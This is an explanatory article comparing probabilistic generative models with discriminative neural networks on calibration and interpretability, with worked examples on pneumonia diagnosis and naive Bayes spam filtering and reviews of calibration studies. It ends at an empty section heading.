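# Calibration and interpretability as reasons to prefer probabilistic generative models over discriminative neural networks

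## The argument and the terms it rests on

A generative model is a mathematical account of how data arise. A computer can use it to produce artificial examples that resemble real ones, and to infer what probably produced an observed example. A discriminative model takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns the probability of each possible label, without modelling how the input arose. Most neural networks that recognise images are discriminative.

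Some researchers argue that probabilistic generative models deserve more trust than discriminative networks, at least when people have chosen the models' hidden variables to represent real things. They say that people can inspect and control such a model, and that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Others respond that large, flexible networks have performed better on most tasks, that their probabilities can be just as reliable, and that a probabilistic model of the same size would be hardly easier to interpret.

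The Probabilistic Computation Project states the first position most boldly. Its website points to MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, which MIT says is led by the research scientist Vikash Mansinghka. The group works on probabilistic programming, in which a programmer writes a generative model as code that makes random choices, and inference software works out which choices probably produced the data. ProbComp (2026) claims that, unlike neural networks, probabilistic programs "can report what they know, what they don't ...", and engineers can design them in modules, debug them and test them. The group adds, more cautiously, that scaling up such programs may be far more efficient and controllable than scaling up neural networks. A 2023 MIT News report on a tool from Mansinghka's group quotes the hope behind the work, that systems "aware of their uncertainty" will be crucial for reliability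 and safety.

The argument rests on three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The claim about inspection is that a person can look at the hidden variables and see why the model gave its answer. The claim about control is that a person can set those variables by hand to determine what the model produces, or write known facts into the model. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, emphasizes that if we know X causes Y, we can hard-code that relation and leave only the unknown ones to be learned. The claim about uncertainty is that the model's probabilities accurately measure how often it will be right. Welling supports the generative side but concedes that, with plenty of labelled data, a direct mapping from inputs to labels will generally classify better.

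The case for discriminative models is older than deep learning. Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, advised that one should "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". For example, a doctor who wants a diagnosis does not need a model of everything an X-ray might show, and errors in that model can lead to a wrong diagnosis. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) quotes the maxim and disputes what it describes as a prevailing consensus in favour of discriminative classifiers.

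Rich Sutton objects to building hand-designed structure into AI systems, whereas Vapnik objects to modelling the inputs at all, and treating these as one objection causes much confusion. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) opens with the claim that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective" (quoted in Michael Nielsen's notes on the essay). Sutton would leave out any hand-made treatment of space, objects or symmetries, because their complexity is endless. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This is not an argument against generative models as such.

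### One diagnosis, modelled two ways

Take 400 patients with a cough, 200 of whom have pneumonia. Fluid has collected in the lungs of 150 of the patients with pneumonia and 50 of the patients without it. An X-ray shows a shadow in 90% of the patients who have fluid and in 10% of those who do not. The doctor sees the shadow and never sees the fluid. (The figures are invented, to keep the sums short.)

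A generative model of this clinic has three layers: how common pneumonia is, how often fluid goes with it, and how often fluid casts a shadow. Fluid is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and the doctor must infer. This is a structured generative model because the modeller included that variable to represent fluid in a patient's chest.

Now a shadow appears. Among the patients with pneumonia, 135 of the 150 with fluid show one, and so do 5 of the 50 without, which makes 140. The same count for the patients without pneumonia gives 45 plus 15, or 60. So 140 of the 200 patients with a shadow have pneumonia, and the posterior probability of pneumonia, its probability once the evidence is in, is 0.7. Bayes' rule is the general form of this counting:

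P(class | input) = P(input | class) × P(class) / P(input)

P(input | class) is the likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data if the class is correct. P(class) is the prior, the probability of the class before anyone looks at the X-ray. The likelihood of a shadow given pneumonia is 0.7, which happens to equal the posterior in this example. In a clinic where 10% of the patients had pneumonia, the likelihood would still be 0.7, but the posterior would fall to 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21.

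A discriminative model uses the same 400 records, each recording whether there was a shadow and the eventual diagnosis, to learn the probability of pneumonia, which is 0.7 for patients with a shadow and 0.3 for patients without. Logistic regression, the simplest common model of this kind, stores these probabilities as a formula for the log-odds of pneumonia, −0.85 + 1.69 × shadow. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) distinguishes the two approaches in the same way. Logistic regression maps the features directly to P(class | input), while a generative classifier approximates the joint probability of features and class, then applies Bayes' rule to get P(class | input).

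The two models agree exactly on the diagnosis. The generative model also gives a posterior of 0.9 for fluid when the X-ray shows a shadow, since 180 of the 200 patients with a shadow have fluid, and a doctor may take that as the reason for the diagnosis. A user can also set fluid to "present" and generate X-rays, 90% of which will show a shadow. Moving the generative model to the clinic with less pneumonia means changing one number, but anyone who knows both rates of pneumonia can also correct the logistic regression by lowering its constant by 2.2. No similar correction would let a user infer or set fluid in the logistic regression, because nothing in that model corresponds to fluid.

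### Two distinctions, four kinds of model

A model that includes a distribution over its inputs may or may not have parts whose meanings people chose in advance, and the same is true of a model without one.

| | Designed structure | Flexible network |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative** | Naive Bayes | Language model |
| **Discriminative** | Logistic regression | Image classifier |

Naive Bayes models how often each feature occurs within each class and assumes that the features are independent within a class. It has only a few parts, all of them named, as does logistic regression, which has one weight per feature. Neither has a latent variable like the fluid, so they are structured only in a weak sense. The programs ProbComp has in mind are generative and structured, like naive Bayes, but have much more internal structure. An image classifier passes pixels through many layers of numbers to which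 nobody assigned a meaning, and returns class probabilities.

A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. This makes it a generative model: it models how text arises and can produce text. But its internal variables are as undesigned as those of the image classifier, unlike in the usual picture of a generative model, so being generative does not by itself give it any inspection or control that a designed latent variable offers. Each step is also a flexible network's prediction of one item from a given context, so the theory of calibration for discriminative networks applies there too.

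Some systems fit more than one category in the table. In Welling's description of the variational autoencoder, a generative model may take a disease label, a hospital identifier and latent variables for properties such as the size and shape of a brain, and produce a brain scan from them. A second network maps a scan back to a posterior over the latent variables. Training a network to output approximate posteriors, instead of computing them afresh for each scan, is called amortised inference.

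Neuroscientists who debate whether vision is generative or discriminative also use these terms loosely. *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision*, the Simons Foundation's account of a 2021 debate, describes how discriminative models are associated with being fast and feedforward, and generative models with being slow, flexible and good at expressing uncertainty. "If you look in more detail, everything crumbles," the neuroscientist Niko Kriegeskorte told the foundation. James DiCarlo, who spoke for the discriminative side, said that "you're going to have to have a model to test", and in 2021 the generative models of vision ran only on toy problems.

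### What calibration measures

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, then in the long run, 30% of the events they give a 30% probability will happen (Dawid, *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, 1982).

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows how calibration helps with decisions. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. The best policy is then to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Nobody knows the true chance, but if the forecast is calibrated and is the only information available, treating it as the true chance is still the best policy, and the average loss will be what the forecast implies.

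To check a classifier's calibration, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of answers that were right. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also uses the expected calibration error (ECE), which has become the standard single-number summary. ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions.

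For example, a model might make 100 predictions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. Of the 60, 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. Of the 40, 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05.

ECE = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

Recalibration corrects such gaps after training, using a simple function fitted on held-out data. Histogram binning replaces each bin's confidence with the accuracy observed there, so 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.65. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve to the network's raw score, and temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, which leaves the chosen answers unchanged. Guo and colleagues found temperature scaling surprisingly effective on real networks. It could not fix the example above,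 where one group is overconfident and the other underconfident, because a single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction.

A low ECE is weaker evidence than it sounds. Gopalan and Hu point out that a forecaster who always states the average rate is perfectly calibrated. In the clinic, that forecaster would give every patient a 0.5 chance of pneumonia, which matches the rate for the group but doesn't help identify which patients have it. Calibration over a whole population can also hide large errors for a small group, such as patients with an unusual medical history. In addition, a tiny change in the forecasts can change ECE sharply. If the forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.501 for patients with a shadow and 0.499 for the rest, the exact ECE rises from zero to about 0.2, because the two groups now count separately and their real rates are 0.7 and 0.3.

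Proper scoring rules, also called proper losses, distinguish informative forecasters from useless ones, even when both are calibrated. A loss is proper if a forecaster who believes that an event has probability q can expect the lowest loss by stating q. Squared error is proper because the expected loss from stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and only the first term depends on p. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper, and engineers usually minimise it when they train a classifier. In the clinic, both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but always saying 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while the more informative forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.21.

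### Two ways to earn calibrated probabilities

The argument for generative models uses the theorem that exact posteriors are calibrated if the real classes and latent variables follow the model's prior and the data follow the model's distribution given them. In every case where the posterior probability of some event is q, the event has probability q given the data, so across all such cases it happens at rate q. The clinic meets these conditions, and of the 200 patients with a posterior of 0.7 for pneumonia, 140 have it. The posteriors for fluid are calibrated too, even though no doctor recorded it.

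Statisticians use the theorem to test software. In simulation-based calibration (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018, *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*), the tester draws a parameter from the prior, simulates data from it, runs the inference program on those data and records where the true parameter ranks among the posterior samples. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. A U-shaped histogram of ranks means that the posteriors are too narrow, and a hump means that they are too wide. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the check to test whether the inference works for the particular dataset observed. Talts and colleagues note that the original method tests the computation and gives no assurance that the model is rich enough to contain the truth.

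Dawid had proved a similar result about people, that a coherent Bayesian, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. Oakes (1985) spells out that "expects" means with probability one under the forecaster's own prior, so a forecaster with a bad model expects it too. The theorem therefore cannot by itself justify trust in a probabilistic program until someone shows that the program's assumptions fit the world. The guarantee fails when those assumptions exclude the process that produced the data, which statisticians call misspecification. This happens with naive Bayes when features that it treats as independent repeat the same evidence.

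Discriminative models also have a calibration theorem, and it doesn't require knowing how the data arise. Over all possible functions from inputs to probabilities, the one with the lowest expected log loss is the true P(class | input), which is calibrated. Real networks don't reach that minimum, but they don't have to reach it to be calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment applied to its outputs alone would lower its expected loss. For example, if the events given 0.9 happen 80% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the loss. A network can therefore be calibrated even if its probabilities are far from the true P(class | input), as long as training has left no such adjustment that would lower the loss.

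They also prove a version for imperfect models. It considers only gentle adjustments to the model's predictions and uses a smoothed measure of calibration error that does not jump as ECE does. If such adjustments could cut the expected squared error by at most 0.0001, the smoothed calibration error is at most 0.01. A deep network can represent these adjustments with a few extra layers, so one might expect thorough training to find them. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation of why many large networks are calibrated, not a proof.

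Their counterexample shows that a model can minimise a proper loss and still be miscalibrated if it is not flexible enough. In it, one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and an equally common second class between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth rising curve to these steps, so it gives different probabilities to points in the overlap, even though the true probability there is 0.5.

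The discriminative theorem also has a gap, because it concerns the expected loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training examples. Guo and colleagues found that this gap affected the image classifiers of 2017. Once a network classified nearly all its training images correctly, training could still lower the loss by making the network more confident. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test images got worse. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated.

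The reason for this change is less clear. Błasiok and colleagues point to the huge datasets used to train current networks, which make the loss on training data nearly equal to the loss on new data. The measurements of Minderer and colleagues do not fit that explanation neatly. For one network, increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. They suspect that the architecture is responsible. Either way, overconfidence looks like a fault of particular networks and training methods rather than of discriminative models in general.

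For labels, then, the two approaches are closer than the slogans suggest. To be calibrated, a generative model needs to be true and to have accurate inference, while a discriminative network needs to be flexible and to have enough training data of the kind it will be used on. The discriminative theorem doesn't provide calibrated probabilities for things that nobody labelled, like the fluid. Only the generative model offers a probability for those, and how good it is depends on the model's assumptions.

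### Three senses of "interpretable"

Interpretability is less clearly defined than calibration. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as "an ill-defined concept". Both works divide transparency into simulatability (a person can work through the whole model), decomposability (each part has an intuitive explanation) and algorithmic transparency (for Lipton, an understanding of how the training method behaves). A slightly different division is more useful for the argument about generative models.

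A model can be interpretable because its parts are readable, as when each weight belongs to a named feature, or because a person could follow its procedure from input to output in reasonable time. A linear model with a hundred thousand named features meets the first condition but not the second. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, since a very large linear model can be harder to follow than a compact network, and heavily engineered features can leave a linear model's weights without a clear meaning. The same reasoning applies to a probabilistic program with thousands of latent variables.

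The argument depends most on a third sense of interpretability, that a model's parts correspond to how the world works. Lipton's examples show that a model can be readable without this. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Another model, for predicting death from pneumonia, gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This pattern was easy to read from the model and matched the records, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less because of the model's prediction would have removed the care that lowered their risk.

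Designed latent variables are supposed to meet this third standard, but the clinic example shows why design alone cannot ensure that they do. Suppose the model instead assumes that fluid is present in five sixths of patients with pneumonia and one sixth of the others, and that a shadow appears in 80% of patients with fluid and 20% of those without. It still gives a 0.7 chance of pneumonia after a shadow and 0.3 without one, so no number of X-rays and diagnoses could distinguish it from the original. But its posterior probability of fluid after a shadow is 0.8, where the original gave 0.9. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, and finding out which figure is right would require checking patients for fluid directly.

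## Naive Bayes against logistic regression and neural networks

Naive Bayes is one of the simplest generative classifiers. A spam filter, for example, might learn from 1,000 emails, half of them spam, by counting how many of each kind contain a given word. If "prize" appears in 200 of the 500 spam messages and 50 of the 500 legitimate ones, its frequencies are 0.4 and 0.1, so it is four times as common in spam, a likelihood ratio of 4. If "meeting" appears in 25 spam messages and 125 legitimate ones, its ratio is 1/5.

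Naive Bayes multiplies these ratios, as though each word turned up independently of the others within a class. For a message with both words and even prior odds,

odds of spam = 1 × 4 × 1/5 = 0.8

and the probability of spam is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. A full filter does this for every word in its vocabulary, including the absent ones (a message without "prize" gets a factor of 0.6/0.9, or 2/3). Engineers usually add one to each count as well. A word that never appeared in the 500 spam messages then gets a frequency of 1/502 instead of zero, and a single zero would cancel all the other evidence.

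Anyone can trace a naive Bayes spam filter's classification back to particular words and their counts. A company that runs prize draws can edit the filter's frequencies for "prize" in spam and in legitimate email by hand. Naive Bayes is therefore easy to inspect and control, but its model of email is very simple and its probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

### Three copies of one clue

Suppose that "prize", "lottery" and "winner" always appear together because senders copy them from the same template. The three words occur in 200 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones, so 80% of the messages containing them are spam. The second and third words add no evidence, but naive Bayes still multiplies all three ratios. It gets odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a 98.5% probability of spam. For every 1,000 such messages, it would predict about 15 legitimate ones, when there would actually be 200.

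Naive Bayes also errs in the other direction. Of the 750 messages without the trio, 300 are spam, or 40%. Naive Bayes cubes the odds of 2/3 and estimates 23%. Repeated evidence pushes its probabilities towards both 0 and 1.

More email would not help, because the counts would only settle more firmly on 0.4 and 0.1. Those frequencies are correct, but the model is misspecified because the independence assumption used to combine them is false. The error is easy to miss, since the filter still picks the more likely class for both kinds of message. It can mislabel a message, however, when there is other evidence. Suppose a message contains the trio and also "meeting", and "meeting" is independent of the trio within each class. The true odds of spam are 4/5, so the message is probably legitimate, but naive Bayes computes odds of 64/5 and reports a 93% chance of spam.

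Logistic regression also adds up one weight per word to get the log-odds, but it fits all the weights together to predict the labels. The three words are always all present or all absent, so only the sum of their weights matters. In the data, the log-odds are 1.39 when the words are present and −0.41 when they are absent. Logistic regression matches both values with a constant of −0.41 and three weights that add up to 1.79, whereas naive Bayes in effect gives each word the whole 1.79.

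This makes the individual weights harder to interpret. Weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 fit exactly as well as 1.79, 0 and 0, so a reader who sees a zero beside "winner" might wrongly conclude that the word is unrelated to spam. Logistic regression corrects the total that naive Bayes gets wrong, but it loses the clear meaning that each number has in naive Bayes.

scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, a page of documentation for a widely used machine-learning library, reports the same effect on a dataset with two redundant features. Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1 there, and the page gives the independence assumption as the main reason.

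### Fewer examples, higher final error

The case for naive Bayes is that it learns from relatively few examples. Ng and Jordan compared it with logistic regression because both classify by whether a weighted sum is positive and differ only in how they set the weights. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error no higher than that of naive Bayes, because it converges on the best of all possible sets of weights, including the one naive Bayes uses.

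With limited data, naive Bayes can be more accurate than logistic regression, even if logistic regression would be more accurate with more data. For n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n to get close to its final error. Naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n, because each of its parameters is a simple frequency. The chance that any one frequency is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples are enough to estimate many more frequencies. By a standard bound, about 560 messages of each class are enough to estimate every frequency for 1,000 words to within 0.1, with 95% probability, and about 680 are enough for 10,000 words.

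Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate labels, since thousands of small errors could still add up and change the sign of the sum. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that neither class is too rare and that no feature's frequency is too close to 0 or 1. The second condition is hard to satisfy when the features include rare words. The sum must also be far from zero in most cases, which holds if a fixed share of the features carries information about the class and the features are independent, or at least not too strongly dependent, within each class.

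They tested the prediction on 15 small public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was generally more accurate with little training data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. The few exceptions were mostly datasets too small for logistic regression to catch up. The theorem and the tests both concern the share of wrong labels, not whether the probabilities are calibrated.

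Naive Bayes needs fewer examples because it assumes that features are uncorrelated within each class, not simply because it is generative. In 1975, Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with another generative classifier and found only a slight difference in efficiency. Ng and Jordan explain that Efron's generative model estimated every correlation between features, which takes a number of examples proportional to n. Assuming that features are uncorrelated also makes naive Bayes overconfident.

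### Which methods needed recalibration

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, measured the calibration of ten kinds of classifier on eight real two-class problems, including medical records, forest cover and particle physics. For each problem, they used 4,000 cases for training and another 1,000 for recalibration, then drew reliability diagrams on large test sets. They showed the best-calibrated version they had found for each method and problem, so the diagrams somewhat overstate how well calibrated every method is.

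Naive Bayes pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1, as the spam example suggests. The neural networks' predicted probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. Recalibrating the networks helped a little on the forest-cover problem but may have done slight harm on the others. Logistic regression was also well calibrated before any recalibration.

Some discriminative models were also poorly calibrated, though. Support vector machines and boosted trees, which try to separate the classes by a wide margin, pushed their probabilities towards the middle, the opposite fault from naive Bayes. After recalibration, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities.

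Recalibration also helps naive Bayes if the correcting curve has the right shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression works better than Platt scaling, whose S-shaped curve bends in the wrong direction to correct this error. In *Beta calibration*, Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) designed a more flexible curve that is as easy to fit as Platt scaling's logistic curve and outperformed it on naive Bayes in extensive experiments.

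But no such curve can undo the double counting in each message. Suppose that three other words, each with a ratio of 4, are independent. A message containing them also gets 98.5%, this time correctly. If such messages are as common as those with the copied trio, recalibration will give both kinds about 89%, which is right on average but too low for messages with the independent words and too high for those with the copied trio.

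### Deep networks, from overconfident to underconfident

Earlier neural networks were well calibrated, but the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident. Guo and colleagues identified depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, as important influences on calibration. But correcting a network with temperature scaling takes much less work than finding out which of a naive Bayes model's features overlap.

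The trend had reversed by 2021, when a comparison by Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated image classifiers included two recent designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses convolutions, the small filters that earlier networks slide across an image. Within a family, larger networks still tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on images like those in their training data, but they were better calibrated under distribution shift.

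Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image networks are underconfident rather than overconfident. They tested three recent designs and three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was underconfident, with 86.2% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's disadvantage was a uniform lack of confidence that adjusting a single parameter could correct.

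Underconfidence helped calibration when the images changed. Distribution shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets a network's initial underconfidence. On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the ECE of the recent networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Recalibration removes this benefit. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.034.

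A hospital could not rely on these rankings alone to choose a network. On four medical imaging datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation. This result is hard to reconcile with any general rule about architecture based on web photographs. Researchers are still looking for ways to train for accuracy and calibration together, which is the aim of *Calibration in One Go* (2026). Meanwhile, users have to measure the calibration of their own network on the kind of data it will process.

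### The comparison repeated with transformers

All of these networks were discriminative. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Amazon compared generative and discriminative transformers, which is a fairer test than comparing naive Bayes with a deep network. They trained every model from scratch so that none could benefit from pretraining. They note that Xue and Titterington challenged the original result on sample size in 2008, with both experiments and theory.

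The discriminative model was an encoder, which reads the text and outputs class probabilities. The most direct generative alternative was an autoregressive model, which predicts a text token by token given the label. To classify a review, it computes the likelihood of the whole review once under each label and picks the label with the highest result. A second version put the label after the text, so that the model could predict it in a single pass. A diffusion model learned to restore masked tokens, including the label, from text with progressively more tokens masked. The fifth method, a masked language model like BERT, fills in blanks. Kasa and colleagues call it pseudo-generative because it never models the text's full probability.

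The experiments compared five methods on nine datasets of news, reviews and tweets, with seven training-set sizes from 128 examples upwards, three model sizes and three random seeds. Testing every combination took 2,835 runs.

| Model size | Little training data | Full training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
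| 12 layers | Autoregressive and diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked language model best |

The pattern that Ng and Jordan described appears clearly only at the middle size. One-layer generative models never performed well enough to have an advantage with little data, and at twelve layers the encoder was not the best model even with all the data. The generative models also used more computation. At twelve layers on the full datasets, the encoder trained in two to five hours, while the generative models took at least five.

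The encoder did better on calibration. Kasa and colleagues show the results in most detail for SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The encoder was well calibrated at every training-set size, and the masked language model matched it only when data were plentiful. The diffusion model was one of the most accurate with little data, but its calibration could not be compared because the version Kasa and colleagues used gives only yes-or-no outputs. They recommend the autoregressive model with the label in front as the best generative option when data are scarce and the probabilities matter. Larger models were no better calibrated than small ones, and sometimes worse.

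Like the spam filter, a generative text classifier computes its log-odds for a label by summing over all the tokens, so small errors can add up. If each of 25 tokens contributes an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the log-odds are off by 2.5, and a true 50% becomes 92%. Training an encoder on labels penalizes this mistake directly, but training a model to predict text may barely penalize it, because the error on each token is so small. Kasa and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they did not study pretrained models or distribution shift, where the results may differ.

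### A full Bayesian treatment of a wrong model

If every frequency between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, a fully Bayesian spam filter makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, including about 98% for the copied trio. Naive Bayes treats its estimated frequencies as exact, so a defender of generative models may object that it is hardly Bayesian. A proper Bayesian would put a probability distribution over every frequency and average the predictions. After k occurrences in N messages, that average is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is the "add one" rule that engineers already use.

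Averaging over frequencies accounts for uncertainty within a model but still assumes independence. A Bayesian could instead compare several models, which works if one of them is right. If all of them are wrong, the posterior can still put nearly all its probability on one of them.

Suppose half of all emails contain a link, but one model puts the share at 40% and another at 60%. Each model starts with a probability of 0.5, and since they are equally wrong, their probabilities should stay near 0.5. But each email with a link multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each email without one divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend on the difference between the two counts. In 10,000 emails, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 100, and a difference of 12 is enough to raise one model's probability above 99%. This happens in about nine of every ten samples, and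 chance determines which model is favoured.

When one model is only slightly better than the other, it takes a lot of data for the posterior to favour it reliably. If the true share is 50.1%, the 60% model is slightly less wrong, and the posterior will eventually favour it. But after 10,000 emails, about 40% of the posteriors above 99% still favour the worse model. It takes around a million emails for the posterior to favour the better model 98% of the time.

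Something similar happens in evolutionary biology, where researchers compare DNA or protein sequences to reconstruct how species branched from common ancestors. Each candidate tree, together with a model of how sequences change, is a structured generative model of the data. Bayesian software often gives one tree a posterior probability close to 100%, sometimes when that tree is clearly wrong. A major reason for this overconfidence may be that the models being compared are nearly equally wrong.

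*Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) compared these posteriors with the bootstrap, which resamples the sequences many times and counts how often a group of species reappears. On real proteins, the posterior reached 100% for groups that reappeared in only about 80% of the resamples. This gap suggests that the posteriors are overconfident but does not prove it, because a bootstrap percentage is not the probability that a group is real.

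Simulations give a clearer answer because the researchers know the true tree. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* describes simulations in which the average posterior agreed with the share of correct trees when the priors precisely matched the conditions that generated the data. With vague priors, the two could differ. When two distantly related lineages had both changed a great deal, the posterior tended to be too high for the wrong tree that groups them together.

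Biologists now have better checks, but different checks find different faults. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* applies simulation-based calibration, which tests the computation rather than the model, to a family of horseflies, and all the parameters pass. A separate check finds that the trees inferred from the data differ slightly in shape from those the fitted model would generate, which shows that the model of how the family branched is misspecified.

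### Missing features

Generative models have some advantages unrelated to overconfidence, such as being able to handle an input with parts missing. If a filter cannot read an image that might contain the word "prize", naive Bayes adds the probabilities that the word is present and that it is absent. Within each class these sum to 1, so the word's factor drops out and the classification depends on the remaining words. Logistic regression has a weight for that feature but no model of its value, so an engineer must fill in a guess or train the classifier on incomplete examples.

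Proponents of discriminative models reply that a missing value is often evidence in itself. Dropping the missing feature's factor is safe only if, given the observed features, the reason it is missing is unrelated to the class. Spammers who put text in images to get past filters violate that condition. A generative model can represent such behaviour, but someone must also model how values go missing, whereas a discriminative model can take "this value is missing" as another input.

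Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, used both approaches on data from the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban treaty. Software combines signals from 45 seismic stations into candidate events, and human analysts reject more than half of them. One clue that a candidate is false is the lack of a signal from a station that should have detected a real earthquake or explosion. The researchers used the physics of seismic waves to model which stations would detect a real event, when, and how strongly. They then scored how well each part of the model fit a candidate and used the scores as features in a logistic regression.

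They then tested the classifiers on a year of data, 61,658 events, and scored them by how often a real event ranked above a false one:

| Classifier | Correctly ranked pairs | False events rejected while keeping 95% of real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fit of recorded signals only | 87.6% | 34.6% |
| Logistic regression, fit of signals and silences | 92.5% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, raw pattern of active and detecting stations | 93.1% | 64.2% |
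| Random forest, raw pattern and physics features | 94.8% | 71.7% |

Leaving out the silent stations discarded much of the evidence. A random forest, a flexible discriminative method that averages many decision trees, did slightly better with raw indicators than the logistic regression did with physics-based inputs. The forest did better still with both, so the physics-based inputs contained information that it had not learned from more than half a million events. The logistic regression is easier to interpret, because an analyst can see whether it rejected an event because of the timing, the strength of the signals or the silent stations.

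### Changed base rates

The other advantage of a generative classifier is that it needs only new prior odds when the classes become more or less common, as in the move to a clinic with less pneumonia. If the spam filter moves to an office where only 10% of email is spam, the prior odds become 1 to 9, and the filter's probability that a message containing only "prize" is spam falls from 80% to 31%.

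Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generative vs. Discriminative Modeling Under the Lens of Uncertainty Quantification* that a change in class proportions exposes a basic difference between generative and discriminative models. In a generative model, the class prior is an explicit term that a user can set. A discriminative model's predictions depend implicitly on the class proportions in its training data, so they are biased towards the classes that were common there, and collecting more data with the same proportions does not remove the bias. They add that unlabelled inputs can improve a generative model, because they show what inputs look like, whereas a purely discriminative model learns nothing from them.

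Anyone who knows both proportions can correct a discriminative model for base rates too, as with the logistic regression in the clinic. For the message with "prize", that also gives 31%. Patrone and Kearsley (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, go further in *Probabilistic Consistency in Machine Learning and Its Connection to Uncertainty Quantification*. They call the distinction between generative and discriminative classifiers "superficial", because the two differ only in whether P(input | class) is explicit or implicit in the model.

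Their argument works even for a classifier that outputs only labels. One could retrain it for every possible share of spam and note the share at which its label for a given message changes. For the message with "prize", the best possible classifier switches from "legitimate" to "spam" when spam makes up 20% of email, since 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1. This switching point gives the likelihood ratio of 4, even though nobody modelled the words. The theory mostly assumes unlimited data, and it recovers only ratios between classes, which are not enough to generate an email or to judge whether one is unlike anything seen before.

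Both methods of correction also assume that only the frequency of each class has changed, not what its messages look like, and both carry over any error in the original odds. For a message with the copied trio in the new office, the true probability of spam is 31%, which a calibrated logistic regression gives after correction. Naive Bayes starts from odds of 64 to 1 and gives 88%, even with its explicit prior set correctly.

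## Probabilistic programs, from handwritten characters to models written by language models

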